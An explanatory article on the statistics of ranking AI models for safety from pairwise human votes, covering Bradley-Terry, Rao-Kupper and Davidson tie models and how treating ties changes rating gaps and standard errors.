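# Ranking AI models on safety from pairwise human judgements with ties

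## Comparing models in pairs and turning votes into a ranking

Pairwise evaluation ranks AI models by asking people to compare them two at a time. A person sees answers from two models to the same prompt, usually without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns thousands of these votes into a ranking. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website that opened in 2023 and ranks large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its voters mostly say which answer they prefer overall, but evaluators can use the same method to ask a narrower question, such as which answer is safer.

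Suppose someone writes that they can't sleep, have drunk several glasses of wine, and want to know how many sleeping pills they can take. Model A declines to answer and gives a helpline number. Model B explains that alcohol and sleeping pills together can stop a person's breathing, advises against taking any tonight, and asks whether the person is all right. Three voters are asked which answer is safer. The first picks A because it contains nothing the person could misuse. The second picks B because it warns the person of the danger. The third thinks both models handled the request well and picks neither. The third vote is a tie, meaning a vote that names neither answer as better, and the other two are decisive votes. Ties can outnumber decisive votes on this kind of question. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a tie rate (the share of all votes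 that are ties) of 65% on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when the same people were asked which model was better overall.

### Why compare instead of score

Evaluators could instead ask people to score each answer, say from one to ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that it is hard to hold so many users to one grading standard. A harsh voter might give a five to an answer that a lenient voter gives a seven, but they can still agree on which of two answers is better.

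Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad, which is an absolute verdict, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models, so an absolute label from 2023 did not mean the same thing a year later. The comparisons held steady, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in 2024.

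A single score is also often significantly noisier than a single comparison, as *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on a variety of tasks. But a pair of scores already shows which item is rated higher, so asking for comparisons instead helps only if people make them accurately enough to offset the lost detail. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) showed that, when judgements are spread evenly, the error of both methods scales in the same way with the number of items and judgements. The choice therefore depends mainly on how noisy each kind of judgement is, and evaluators have to find that out for safety questions too.

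A vote for A doesn't record whether A was slightly or vastly safer, or whether either answer was acceptable. Comparisons can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. The evidence for this comes from AI models acting as judges, so it only suggests that human voters might do the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two OpenAI models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, neither statistically significant. When the same judges had to choose between the answers, they still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no gap in score, the winner changed from one run to the next. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) found that comparisons often favoured worse answers that were more assertive or wordier. The same bias might favour a confident refusal in a safety vote.

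### The Bradley-Terry model

The share of votes a model wins depends on its opponents, so ranking models by that share would favour those compared mostly with weak models. This is a problem on Arena because Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed voters more pairs of models similar in quality, where extra votes were most useful. There are also too many pairs to test each one thoroughly, since 28 models make 378 pairs.

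The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one competitor beats another. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first documented it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each competitor has a positive weight *w*, and its chance of winning is its share of the two weights:

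$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

If A has a weight of 3 and B has a weight of 2, A should win three votes in five.

It is usually easier to work with the natural logarithm of the weight. This is the competitor's strength, *s*. The odds of A winning are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In these terms the formula becomes a subtraction:

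$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B$$

If 100 people cast decisive votes between models A and B, and A wins 60 to 40, the odds in A's favor are 60/40 = 1.5. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(1.5), or about 0.405. If the models were equally strong, the difference would be zero and each would have an even chance of winning.

Statisticians find the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed votes as probable as possible. With only two competitors, A's estimated chance of winning is the share of votes A received. If A wins 60 of 100 votes, that result is about 7.5 times as probable if A's true chance of winning is 60% as it is if the chance is 50%, and no other value makes it more probable than 60% does. With many competitors, a computer searches for the set of strengths that best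 fits all the pairs at once.

This joint fit lets the method compare models that have never been paired. If A beats B by 60 to 40 and B beats C by 60 to 40, the two differences in strength add up to 0.811, or odds of 2.25. A should therefore beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has voted on that pair. Chains like this have to connect all the models, or there is no common ranking. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the strengths are finite exactly when, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, a model in each group has beaten a model in the other at least once. If a model never loses a vote, its best-fitting strength is infinite.

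Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from Arpad Elo's rating system for chess players. The conversion multiplies each strength by 400/ln(10), or about 174, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The 60-to-40 result becomes a gap of about 70 points. Gaps that look large on this scale can reflect modest preferences. In a sample leaderboard that LMArena published with its ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, the top model was rated 1124 and the tenth 1061. On the usual conversion, voters would prefer the top model to the tenth about 59% of the time.

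Adding the same constant *c* to every strength changes none of these predictions, because (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *c*) − (*s*<sub>B</sub> + *c*) = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>. If A and B have strengths of 0.405 and 0, or of 10.405 and 10, the difference is still 0.405 and A still wins 60% of the votes. Votes therefore determine only the differences between strengths, and the analyst has to choose a zero point by convention. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero, while Petrova and colleagues made all the strengths add up to zero.

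### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The formula gives each competitor a single strength for all prompts and voters. This is a drastic simplification, because the 378 pairs among 28 models could in principle have 378 unrelated probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry model describes them all with 27 differences in strength. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that the model can't represent cycles like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other.

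In a milder conflict, A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A and C split their 100 votes evenly. Under the best-fitting strengths, A would beat C about 57% of the time and B about 53% of the time, but the actual shares were 50% and 60%. Something similar could easily happen with safety, since a model may be careful with questions about weapons and careless with questions about self-harm. Its strength would then be an average that depends on the mix of prompts.

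The standard analysis also treats votes as independent, meaning that once the models' strengths are known, one vote does not help predict another. But real votes come in clusters, because one person can cast many. Arena's roughly 240,000 votes up to January 2024 came from about 90,000 users, and its *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) used Arena data that did not identify voters, so there was no way to tell which votes came from the same person. If one person with an unusual idea of safety votes fifty times, the standard analysis counts those votes as fifty separate pieces of evidence, and the margin of error comes out too small.

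Some of the ways votes depart from the Bradley-Terry formula are easier to correct. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (May 2026) reported that voters in one type of comparison favoured whichever answer appeared on the left. Arena added a term for this bias to its Bradley-Terry fit so that an answer's position would no longer affect the model's rating.

The original formula also doesn't allow for ties, because its two probabilities add up to one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes how analysts can give ties their own weight in the calculation or discard them. Some extensions of the formula give a tie its own probability. How analysts handle ties matters little when ties are rare, but ties may make up most of the data on safety questions.

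### Three kinds of ballot

The number of ties depends partly on the options voters have. A forced choice offers only A or B. TTS Arena, a site that compares synthetic voices, uses this ballot, and TTS Arena's *Voting* gives the rule as "One choice, no skips." The voter who thought both sleeping-pill answers were fine would still have to pick a winner, perhaps the longer answer or the one on the left. That vote would look the same as one from a person with a strong opinion.

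Some of Arena's data now has the same form, although voters can skip the comparison. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two random models, and since May it has counted these votes in its rankings. Arena doesn't use the skips, so every remaining vote has a winner, and the ranking doesn't reflect how often voters had no preference.

A three-option ballot lets voters declare a tie. Petrova and colleagues used this design for HUMAINE, a survey of 23,404 people in the US and UK who talked to two anonymous models at once and compared them on five qualities. The options were "Model A better", "Tie" and "Model B better". Voters can choose "Tie" because they are undecided or because they find both answers appalling, and the recorded votes don't distinguish between these reasons.

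Splitting the tie option in two fixes that problem. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, listeners could choose Model A, Model B, "Both Good" or "Both Bad". Arena's original ballot also had four options, but it offered a plain "tie" alongside "both are bad". On either ballot, a voter who chooses the both-bad option is judging the two answers against a standard of acceptability as well as against each other. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent that extra information, because its strengths describe only how the competitors compare with each other.

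### Three claims a safety ranking may make

If a leaderboard ranks model A above model B for safety, a reader could take this to mean that people judged A safer. The votes support that claim fairly directly, as long as it includes who voted and what they asked. HUMAINE's participants, for example, picked their own topics, and most of the conversations were requests for information. A ranking from such conversations describes how safe the models seemed in everyday use, which might be quite different from how safe they seem when someone is trying to get dangerous help.

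A stronger reading is that A really is safer than B. This is a claim about behaviour, and votes are evidence for it only if voters can recognise harm. Suppose Model B had given a warm, careful-sounding answer with a wrong dose. A pharmacist would probably notice, but many voters would not, and another ten thousand votes from similar people would only make the wrong result look more certain. Even expert voters can't find the difference if the prompts never cover the situations in which B is dangerous.

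Two organisations that rank models by votes also measure behaviour separately. Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE, runs an alignment leaderboard that tests models in 904 multi-turn scenarios on qualities such as honesty and safety. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which looks for failures such as unauthorised actions in real sessions where models work as agents. These measures have their own weaknesses, but they don't depend on which answer a voter prefers.

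The ranking can't establish the most ambitious claim, that A is safe, because it gives only differences in strength between models. That claim would need an anchor, a fixed reference point such as the line between safe and unsafe answers. A could be 70 points above B when both models are harmless or when both regularly give answers that could get someone killed.

Ties matter for all three claims and raise two questions. The statistical question is whether counting ties as half a win, dropping them or modelling them directly changes the order of the models, the gaps between them and the uncertainty. The other is what a tie can show about safety, since a voter may press the same button for two harmless answers, two harmful ones, or two borderline answers that they can't tell apart.

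## Two ways to give a tie a probability

Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model takes some probability from A's chance of winning and some from B's. How much to take from each depends on why people vote for ties. A voter comparing the two sleeping-pill answers might slightly prefer one but find the difference too small to pick a winner. Or the voter might treat "tie" as a third option and weigh it against picking A or B.

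The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each add one parameter to the Bradley-Terry model to set how common ties are. The Rao-Kupper model, which P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967, treats a tie as a difference too small to call, while the Davidson model, which Roger Davidson published in 1970, treats it as a third option. The two models can produce quite different gaps between competitors from the same votes.

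### A difference too small to call

Judges in comparison experiments frequently have no real preference in some of the pairs they see, according to *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a Virginia Tech thesis. The Rao-Kupper model explains these ties with a threshold. In the model, each voter forms an impression of how much safer A's answer is than B's, which equals the difference in strength, *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>, plus an error that changes from vote to vote. The voter picks A if the impression is above a threshold η, picks B if it is below −η, and votes for a tie if it falls in between.

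The model assumes that the errors follow the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The chance of an error below *x* is then 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−x</sup>), so the chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = P(s_A - s_B + \text{error} > \eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B - \eta)}}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by A's weight, and writing θ for *e*<sup>η</sup>, turns this into a formula much like the original one. The same steps give B's chance, and the tie gets whatever is left:

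$$\begin{aligned}
P(A \text{ wins}) &= \frac{w_A}{w_A + \theta w_B} \\
P(B \text{ wins}) &= \frac{w_B}{w_B + \theta w_A} \\
P(\text{tie}) &= \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\, w_A w_B}{(w_A + \theta w_B)(w_B + \theta w_A)}
\end{aligned}$$

Each win formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with the opponent's weight multiplied by θ. It's as if each competitor had to overcome a handicap to win, and a contest that neither wins is a tie. If A has a weight of 3 and B has a weight of 2, the Bradley-Terry model gives A 60% of the votes. With θ equal to 2, the Rao-Kupper model gives A 43%, B 25% and ties 32%. When the threshold is zero, θ is 1, so there are no ties and the win formulas are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

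W. A. Glenn and H. A. David had already used a threshold in 1960. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), they added it to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older model similar to Bradley-Terry but with normally distributed errors. Rao and Kupper did the same on the logistic scale, which keeps the formulas short. Choosing the normal or the logistic curve makes little practical difference once their scales are matched, as the example below shows.

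### A tie as a third option

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, an assumption about how people choose that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. As Fang and colleagues explain, the axiom says that adding or removing other options doesn't change the relative chances of picking one option over another. If diners pick tea twice as often as coffee, they should still do so after the café adds juice to the menu. Under the axiom, every option has a weight, and the probability of picking it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options on offer. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

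A ballot with a tie button is a menu with three options, so the tie needs a weight too. The axiom doesn't say what the weight should be. Davidson set it to a constant, ν (the Greek letter nu), times the geometric mean of the two competitors' weights, which is the square root of their product:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(A \text{ wins}) &= \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + \nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}} \\
P(B \text{ wins}) &= \frac{w_B}{w_A + w_B + \nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}} \\
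P(\text{tie}) &= \frac{\nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}{w_A + w_B + \nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}
\end{aligned}$$

With weights of 3 and 2 and a ν of 1, A gets 40% of the votes, B gets 27% and 33% are ties. A still wins three decisive votes for every two that B wins, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the Rao-Kupper example above, which used the same weights, A won 12 decisive votes for every 7 that B won.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that the geometric mean has the same units as the weights, so doubling every weight still changes nothing. It also makes ties most likely between equals. The ordinary average has the same units too, but it would make the tie's weight a fixed fraction of *w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>, so two equals would tie no more often than a champion and a beginner. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry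 Models*, gives Davidson's reason for choosing the geometric mean, which is that the logarithms of the weights place competitors on a linear scale. On that scale the tie sits halfway between A and B, shifted up or down by the logarithm of ν.

Davidson's formula can also be read as two steps. The voter first decides whether to name a winner and, if so, chooses between A and B exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* therefore classes it as a "gated" model. The chance of naming a winner rises with the gap between the competitors, but the tie parameter doesn't affect who wins once the voter has decided to pick. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, considers this an advantage, because adding ties then doesn't distort the comparison between the competitors.

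The axiom is the weak point. In its best-known counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the axiom implies that the commuter's chance of driving falls from a half to a third, although the blue bus should mostly take passengers from the red one. Adding a tie button might be a similar case. The axiom implies that the same proportion of voters would switch to it from A as from B, however strongly each group felt. In the Rao-Kupper model, the voters with the weakest leanings switch.

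### What one tie adds to the estimate

Analysts fit both models by maximum likelihood, so the effect of a tie on the ranking depends on how its probability enters the calculation. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie is the probability of an A win times the probability of a B win, times a factor that depends only on the threshold:

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1) \times P(A \text{ wins}) \times P(B \text{ wins})$$

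A tie therefore enters the likelihood as one win for A and one win for B. If 1,000 votes split into 210 for A, 140 for B and 650 for a tie, the likelihood includes the probability of an A win 210 + 650 = 860 times and the probability of a B win 140 + 650 = 790 times.

In the Davidson model the tie's weight contains the square root of *w*<sub>A</sub> and the square root of *w*<sub>B</sub>, so each tie contributes half a power of each weight. The likelihood of the same table is

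$$\frac{\nu^{650}\; w_A^{\,535}\; w_B^{\,465}}{\left(w_A + w_B + \nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}\right)^{1000}}$$

A has 210 wins plus half of 650 ties, which makes 535 points, and B has 465. Firth and colleagues show that fitting the model requires only these points and the total number of ties. The fitted strengths make each competitor's expected points equal its actual points. The half-win rule uses the same points but puts them into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives ties no probability, so the gap between A and B comes out different.

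If every competitor meets every other equally often, Davidson's ranking is the same as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. The Rao-Kupper model has no such rule, because the value of a tie depends on the opponent. At the tie rate in this example, a tie between equals is worth half a win, but if A wins nine out of ten decisive votes against a weak opponent, a tie with that opponent is worth only about 37% of a win to A. Such a tie therefore counts against A more heavily than it would under Davidson's model.

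### The same votes with two different gaps

With only two competitors, both models can match the table exactly, and the estimates take a few lines of arithmetic. In the Davidson model the odds of an A win against a B win are just the ratio of the weights:

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \frac{210}{140} = 1.5, \qquad s_A - s_B = \ln 1.5 = 0.405, \qquad \nu = \frac{650}{\sqrt{210 \times 140}} = 3.79$$

The Rao-Kupper model compares each kind of win with everything else. A won 210 votes and failed to win 790, while B won 140 and failed to win 860:

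$$\begin{aligned}
(s_A - s_B) - \eta &= \ln\frac{210}{790} = -1.325 \\
-(s_A - s_B) - \eta &= \ln\frac{140}{860} = -1.815
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives a difference in strength of 0.245. Adding the lines and halving the result gives −η, so the threshold η is 1.57. On the Elo scale, A leads by 70 points according to the Davidson model and by 43 according to the Rao-Kupper model. Both predict exactly 210, 140 and 650 votes.

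The tie parameters also look very different, but they imply nearly the same tie rate between equally strong competitors. With ν = 3.79, that rate is ν/(2 + ν), or 65.5%. A threshold of 1.57 makes θ about 4.81, and the rate is then (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), or 65.6%.

The gaps differ because the models measure different odds. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) places them in two families of methods for graded answers, such as "strongly prefer", "mildly prefer" and "no preference". The Davidson model is in the family that compares neighbouring answers, here A with a tie and a tie with B. Combining these two comparisons cancels out the 650 ties and leaves 210 against 140. Threshold models are in the family that groups answers, so the ties still count as part of "not A" and "not B".

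In the Rao-Kupper model, the 60-to-40 split among decisive votes comes from the two tails of the bell curve, beyond the threshold on either side. A small shift of the whole curve towards A changes the ratio between the tails more than the ratio between the two halves. With more ties, the tails begin further out, so a smaller shift produces a 60-to-40 split. The table below keeps the split at 60 to 40 and changes only the tie rate.

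| Votes for A, votes for B, ties | Davidson gap | Rao-Kupper gap |
|---|---|---|
| 600, 400, 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 540, 360, 100 | 0.405 | 0.368 |
| 480, 320, 200 | 0.405 | 0.337 |
| 210, 140, 650 | 0.405 | 0.245 |
| 60, 40, 900 | 0.405 | 0.213 |

For fairly close competitors, the Davidson gap is roughly the Rao-Kupper gap multiplied by one plus the tie rate. At a 10% tie rate the choice between the two methods hardly matters, but at 65% the Davidson gap is about two thirds larger.

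Scores from different tie models are therefore not comparable. One laboratory could report a 43-point safety lead from a Rao-Kupper fit and another a 70-point lead from a Davidson fit, even if their votes were identical. The predicted shares of wins, losses and ties don't have this problem, so reporting them lets readers compare the two results.

Glenn and David's version gives a third number for the same table, 0.137, because it measures the gap in standard deviations of the voters' errors. Dividing the Rao-Kupper gap by the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, about 1.81, gives 0.135, so the two threshold models give almost the same result in the same units. Davidson's model has no fixed conversion to these units, because the conversion changes with the tie rate.

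### What would happen without the tie button

The two gaps also imply different results for a forced choice. Under Luce's axiom, removing the tie option does not change the odds between A and B, so A should get 60% of the votes. In the Rao-Kupper model, removing the option means setting the threshold to zero. Everyone then votes according to which side of zero their impression falls on, and A gets 56.1%. Of the 650 people who voted for a tie, about 351 would lean towards A and 299 towards B, a more even split than among the people who had picked a winner.

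The original table can't show which prediction is right. An evaluator could find out by randomly assigning voters to a three-option ballot or a forced choice on the same answers, but would need a few thousand votes on each ballot to tell 56% from 60% reliably. This experiment seems worthwhile for safety questions. The threshold is a reasonable description if most ties come from people with faint leanings. But if most come from people who firmly believe that both answers are fine, there may be no leaning for a forced choice to reveal, and neither model was built for that case.

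An ordinary number of votes is unlikely to show whether the Davidson or the Rao-Kupper model fits better, even with many competitors, because the two predict similar tie rates. Suppose both models are set to the tie rates in the example, but A now wins nine out of ten decisive votes. The Davidson model then predicts ties in 53% of votes and the Rao-Kupper model in 50%. For a competitor that wins three out of four decisive votes, the predictions are within one percentage point of each other.

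### When one tie parameter is not enough

Both models use the same tie parameter for every pair, so the tie rate depends only on how far apart the competitors are. Glickman argues that such models are rarely used in practice because they fit real results poorly. One reason is that the tie rate can also depend on how strong the competitors are. He studied 19,453 tournament chess games from 1995 to 2007 between players rated within 200 points of each other. After accounting for the difference in rating, he found that draws were more common when the players' average rating was higher, especially among the strongest players. He suggests this is because strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans.

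Glickman's remedy is to let the tie's weight grow with the average strength of the pair:

$$\text{tie weight} = e^{\beta_0 + (1 + \beta_1)(s_A + s_B)/2}$$

If β₁ is zero, this is Davidson's model with β₀ equal to the logarithm of ν. If β₁ is positive, strong pairs tie more often than weak pairs with the same gap. The odds between A and B stay the same, since the extra term affects only the tie.

In a formula like this, ties depend on how strong both competitors are, but the scale still has no fixed zero, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding a constant *c* to every strength and subtracting β₁*c* from β₀ leaves every probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from the tie rate whether two AI models are both very safe. There is also no reason to assume that the pattern from chess would hold for safety, where two very unsafe models might tie just as often as two very safe ones.

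### A test on 1.37 million votes

The largest test of these models on AI systems is *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). The team used 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots, in data from September 2024. The votes covered 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. The team fitted 30 variants of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, including some that ignored ties.

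With a single tie parameter, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both predicted ties badly, with errors of more than 10%. Some pairs tied much more or less often than their strengths suggested. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each AI model a short list of numbers, called tie factors, and calculated a pair's threshold by adding a contribution from each of the two AI models. Giving each pair its own tie parameter would have added 3,455 numbers, many of them based on few votes. With tie factors, the predicted tie rate can be higher in every comparison involving an AI model that tends to produce ties, and a longer list allows the increase to vary by opponent.

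Ameli and colleagues measured fit by the log-loss per vote, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the fitted model gave to the vote a person cast. Lower is better. They also measured the typical error in the predicted number of ties between two AI models, with more weight on pairs that were compared often. In addition, they fitted each variant to 90% of the data and checked its predictions on the remaining 10%.

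| Model | Tie parameters | Log-loss per vote | Error in ties, all votes | Error in ties, held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | one for all pairs | 1.0095 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao-Kupper | 10 per AI model | 1.0055 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao-Kupper | 20 per AI model | 1.0050 | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson | one for all pairs | 1.0100 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson | 10 per AI model | 1.0057 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
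| Davidson | 20 per AI model | 1.0052 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

The last two columns count votes from datasets of different sizes, so only figures within the same column are comparable. On the data used for fitting, 20 tie factors cut the error for individual pairs to about a sixth. Ameli and colleagues also report improvements of up to about a hundredfold, but these are clearest in each AI model's overall share of ties, which is easier to match when every model has its own tie parameters.

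On the held-out votes, ten factors roughly halved the error, but 20 did no better than a single tie parameter in the Rao-Kupper model and slightly worse in the Davidson model. With more factors, the models had started to fit noise in the data. A safety study with a few thousand votes would have this problem with far fewer factors, so it could probably support only a few extra tie parameters.

Log-loss improved only slightly, and individual votes remained hard to predict even with a much better account of ties. The lowest log-loss among the 30 variants was 1.0044, compared with 1.0095 for the original Rao-Kupper model. That variant also had a covariance term, which lets some AI models perform more erratically than others and lets their performances rise and fall together. Tie factors alone reduced the loss to 1.0050, which is most of the improvement. The typical probability given to the vote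 a person actually cast rose from 36.4% to 36.6%. A forecast that gave every pair the overall tie rate and split the rest evenly between the two models would have a log-loss of about 1.06.

The rankings changed even less. The top AI models kept stable positions in all the variants, while lower-ranked models moved more. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The lowest value between any two of the 30 variants was 0.96, so even the least similar rankings put about 98% of pairs of models in the same order. When the team grouped the rankings by similarity, the main division was between variants with and without covariance. The number of tie factors mattered less to the rankings, although better modelling of ties improved the predictions.

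This is reassuring for general leaderboards but weaker evidence about safety rankings. Arena's voters were comparing answers overall, about four in five picked a winner, and there were more than a million votes. If two thirds of the votes are ties and the models are closely matched, there is much less information to determine the order.

The tie rate is uncertain. The paper gives 20.4%, but Ameli and colleagues' conference slides (2025) put ties at over a third of Arena's data. The gap could plausibly come from both-bad votes, which not all researchers treat as ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, for example, excludes them. If the paper left them out and the slides counted them as ties, both-bad votes would need to make up at least 16% of all votes to bring the total above a third. That is possible, but the slides don't explain their figure, so I can't confirm it. The difference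 would matter a great deal for a safety ranking, because a vote that both answers are unacceptable would either be dropped from the data or count as evidence that the two models are equally good.

### The Davidson model in 2026

Researchers still use both models to rank AI systems. HUMAINE's analysts chose the Davidson model for their survey. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes the Bradley-Terry, Davidson and Rao-Kupper models among its methods for ranking systems on reasoning problems. Each attempt at a problem scores one or zero, so two systems tie when both succeed or both fail. Both cases count equally as ties, although joint success is a much better result than joint failure.

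Simpler methods remain common. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each tie as one half, and corrects rankings for AI judges' tendency to favour the answer they see first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* uses a more complex model. It describes a separate Davidson fit for each feature of a text as the natural classical starting point, then generalises the model to estimate all the features together. An evaluator could similarly assess safety by asking separate questions about, for example, dangerous instructions and missing warnings, with a tie parameter for each question.

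Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, apply the Davidson model to verdicts from AI judges. The Davidson model, like the Bradley-Terry model, can't represent cycles, and they warn that forcing cyclic preferences onto a single scale can distort the ranking. They therefore reword each prompt several times, collect a set of comparisons for each version, and discard the sets with too many cycles before fitting the model.

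They also count it as a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. This pattern can be consistent under the Rao-Kupper model. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1.57 and voters make no errors. A and B differ by only 1, and so do B and C, so voters notice no difference and both pairs tie. But A and C differ by 2, so every voter picks A. Such patterns should be common when ties are as frequent as they are on safety questions, and a filter that treats them as errors could discard the comparisons that reveal a small but real difference.

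## How the treatment of ties changes the order and the uncertainty

Many analysts don't fit a tie model. Some discard the ties and fit the Bradley-Terry model to only the decisive votes. Others count each tie as half a win for both sides and then fit the same model. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes this half-win rule as the simplest way to include ties.

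The treatment of ties sometimes depends on the software. Evalica, a ranking library, has a *bradley terry* function that gives a tie a weight of 0.5 by default. The Bradley-Terry fit in Scorio, another ranking package, ignores ties. Two analysts who ran the same safety votes through these packages could report gaps that differ by a factor of almost three, without either having thought about ties.

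### Two models: one order, several gaps

With only two models, the treatment of ties can't change the order, but it can change the size of the lead. The half-win rule gives both models the same number of extra points, so the model that won more of the decisive votes stays ahead. The table uses the earlier example of 210 votes for A, 140 for B and 650 ties.

| Treatment | Wins credited to A and B | Gap | Elo points |
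|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 210 and 140 | 0.405 | 70 |
| Davidson model | (models ties directly) | 0.405 | 70 |
| Rao-Kupper model | (models ties directly) | 0.245 | 43 |
| Half-win rule | 535 and 465 | 0.140 | 24 |
| Full win to both sides | 860 and 790 | 0.085 | 15 |

The last row shows a cruder rule that *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists among the standard options. That paper also compared the simple rules with the Davidson model on contests between machine-learning algorithms, and the Davidson model unexpectedly fitted much worse. Its predictions of wins and ties were poorly calibrated, which is consistent with the trouble Ameli and colleagues had with a single tie parameter. The overall fit scores are harder to interpret because the Davidson model predicts three outcomes and the simple rules predict only two.

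Discarding ties measures how often model A wins among voters who pick a winner. Counting each tie as half a win for each model measures A's share of all the points, so every tie pulls the result towards 50%. For closely matched models, this shrinks the rating gap to roughly the gap among decisive votes multiplied by one minus the tie rate. A 60-to-40 split among decisive votes becomes a lead of 63 Elo points when 10% of votes are ties and 24 points when 65% are.

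This matters when a site publishes an overall leaderboard and a safety leaderboard side by side. Under the half-win rule, the safety scores would be much closer together, even if the voters who saw a difference agreed just as much on safety as on everything else. A reader might conclude that all the models are about equally safe, when the scores mostly reflect how often voters chose a tie.

### Getting the standard error right

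The half-win rule also makes it easy to miscalculate the uncertainty. Analysts usually judge a gap by *z*, which is the gap divided by its standard error, and call it statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96. Entering 535 wins and 465 losses into the usual Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{535} + \frac{1}{465}} = 0.063, \qquad z = \frac{0.140}{0.063} = 2.2$$

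That formula assumes that all 1,000 people picked a winner, but 650 of them called a tie. A tie always adds half a point to each side, so it contributes almost no randomness. The naive formula gives the uncertainty the analyst would have had after settling every tie with a coin flip. Coin flips are a poor way to break ties because they add noise and make a true difference harder to detect.

The correct calculation starts from how much the points vary from one vote to the next. A's average is 0.535 points per vote, so a win is 0.465 above the average, a loss is 0.535 below it and a tie is only 0.035 below it:

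$$\text{variance per vote} = \frac{210(0.465)^2 + 140(0.535)^2 + 650(0.035)^2}{1000} = 0.086$$

The naive formula assumes a variance of 0.535 × 0.465, or 0.249, which is nearly three times too large. Using the actual variance gives

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{0.086/1000}}{0.249} = 0.037, \qquad z = 3.8$$

Statisticians call this a sandwich standard error, because the formula places the observed variance between two copies of a term from the model. Discarding the ties and using the Davidson model both give a standard error of √(1/210 + 1/140) = 0.109 and a *z* of 3.7. With correct standard errors, all three treatments provide about the same evidence that A is ahead. The naive half-win analysis makes that evidence look much weaker, with a *p*-value of about 0.03 instead of 0.0002.

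Some programs avoid fractions by counting a decisive vote as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. The example then has 1,070 wins for A and 930 for B. The gap is still 0.140, but the naive *z* rises from 2.2 to 3.1 even though the number of votes is unchanged.

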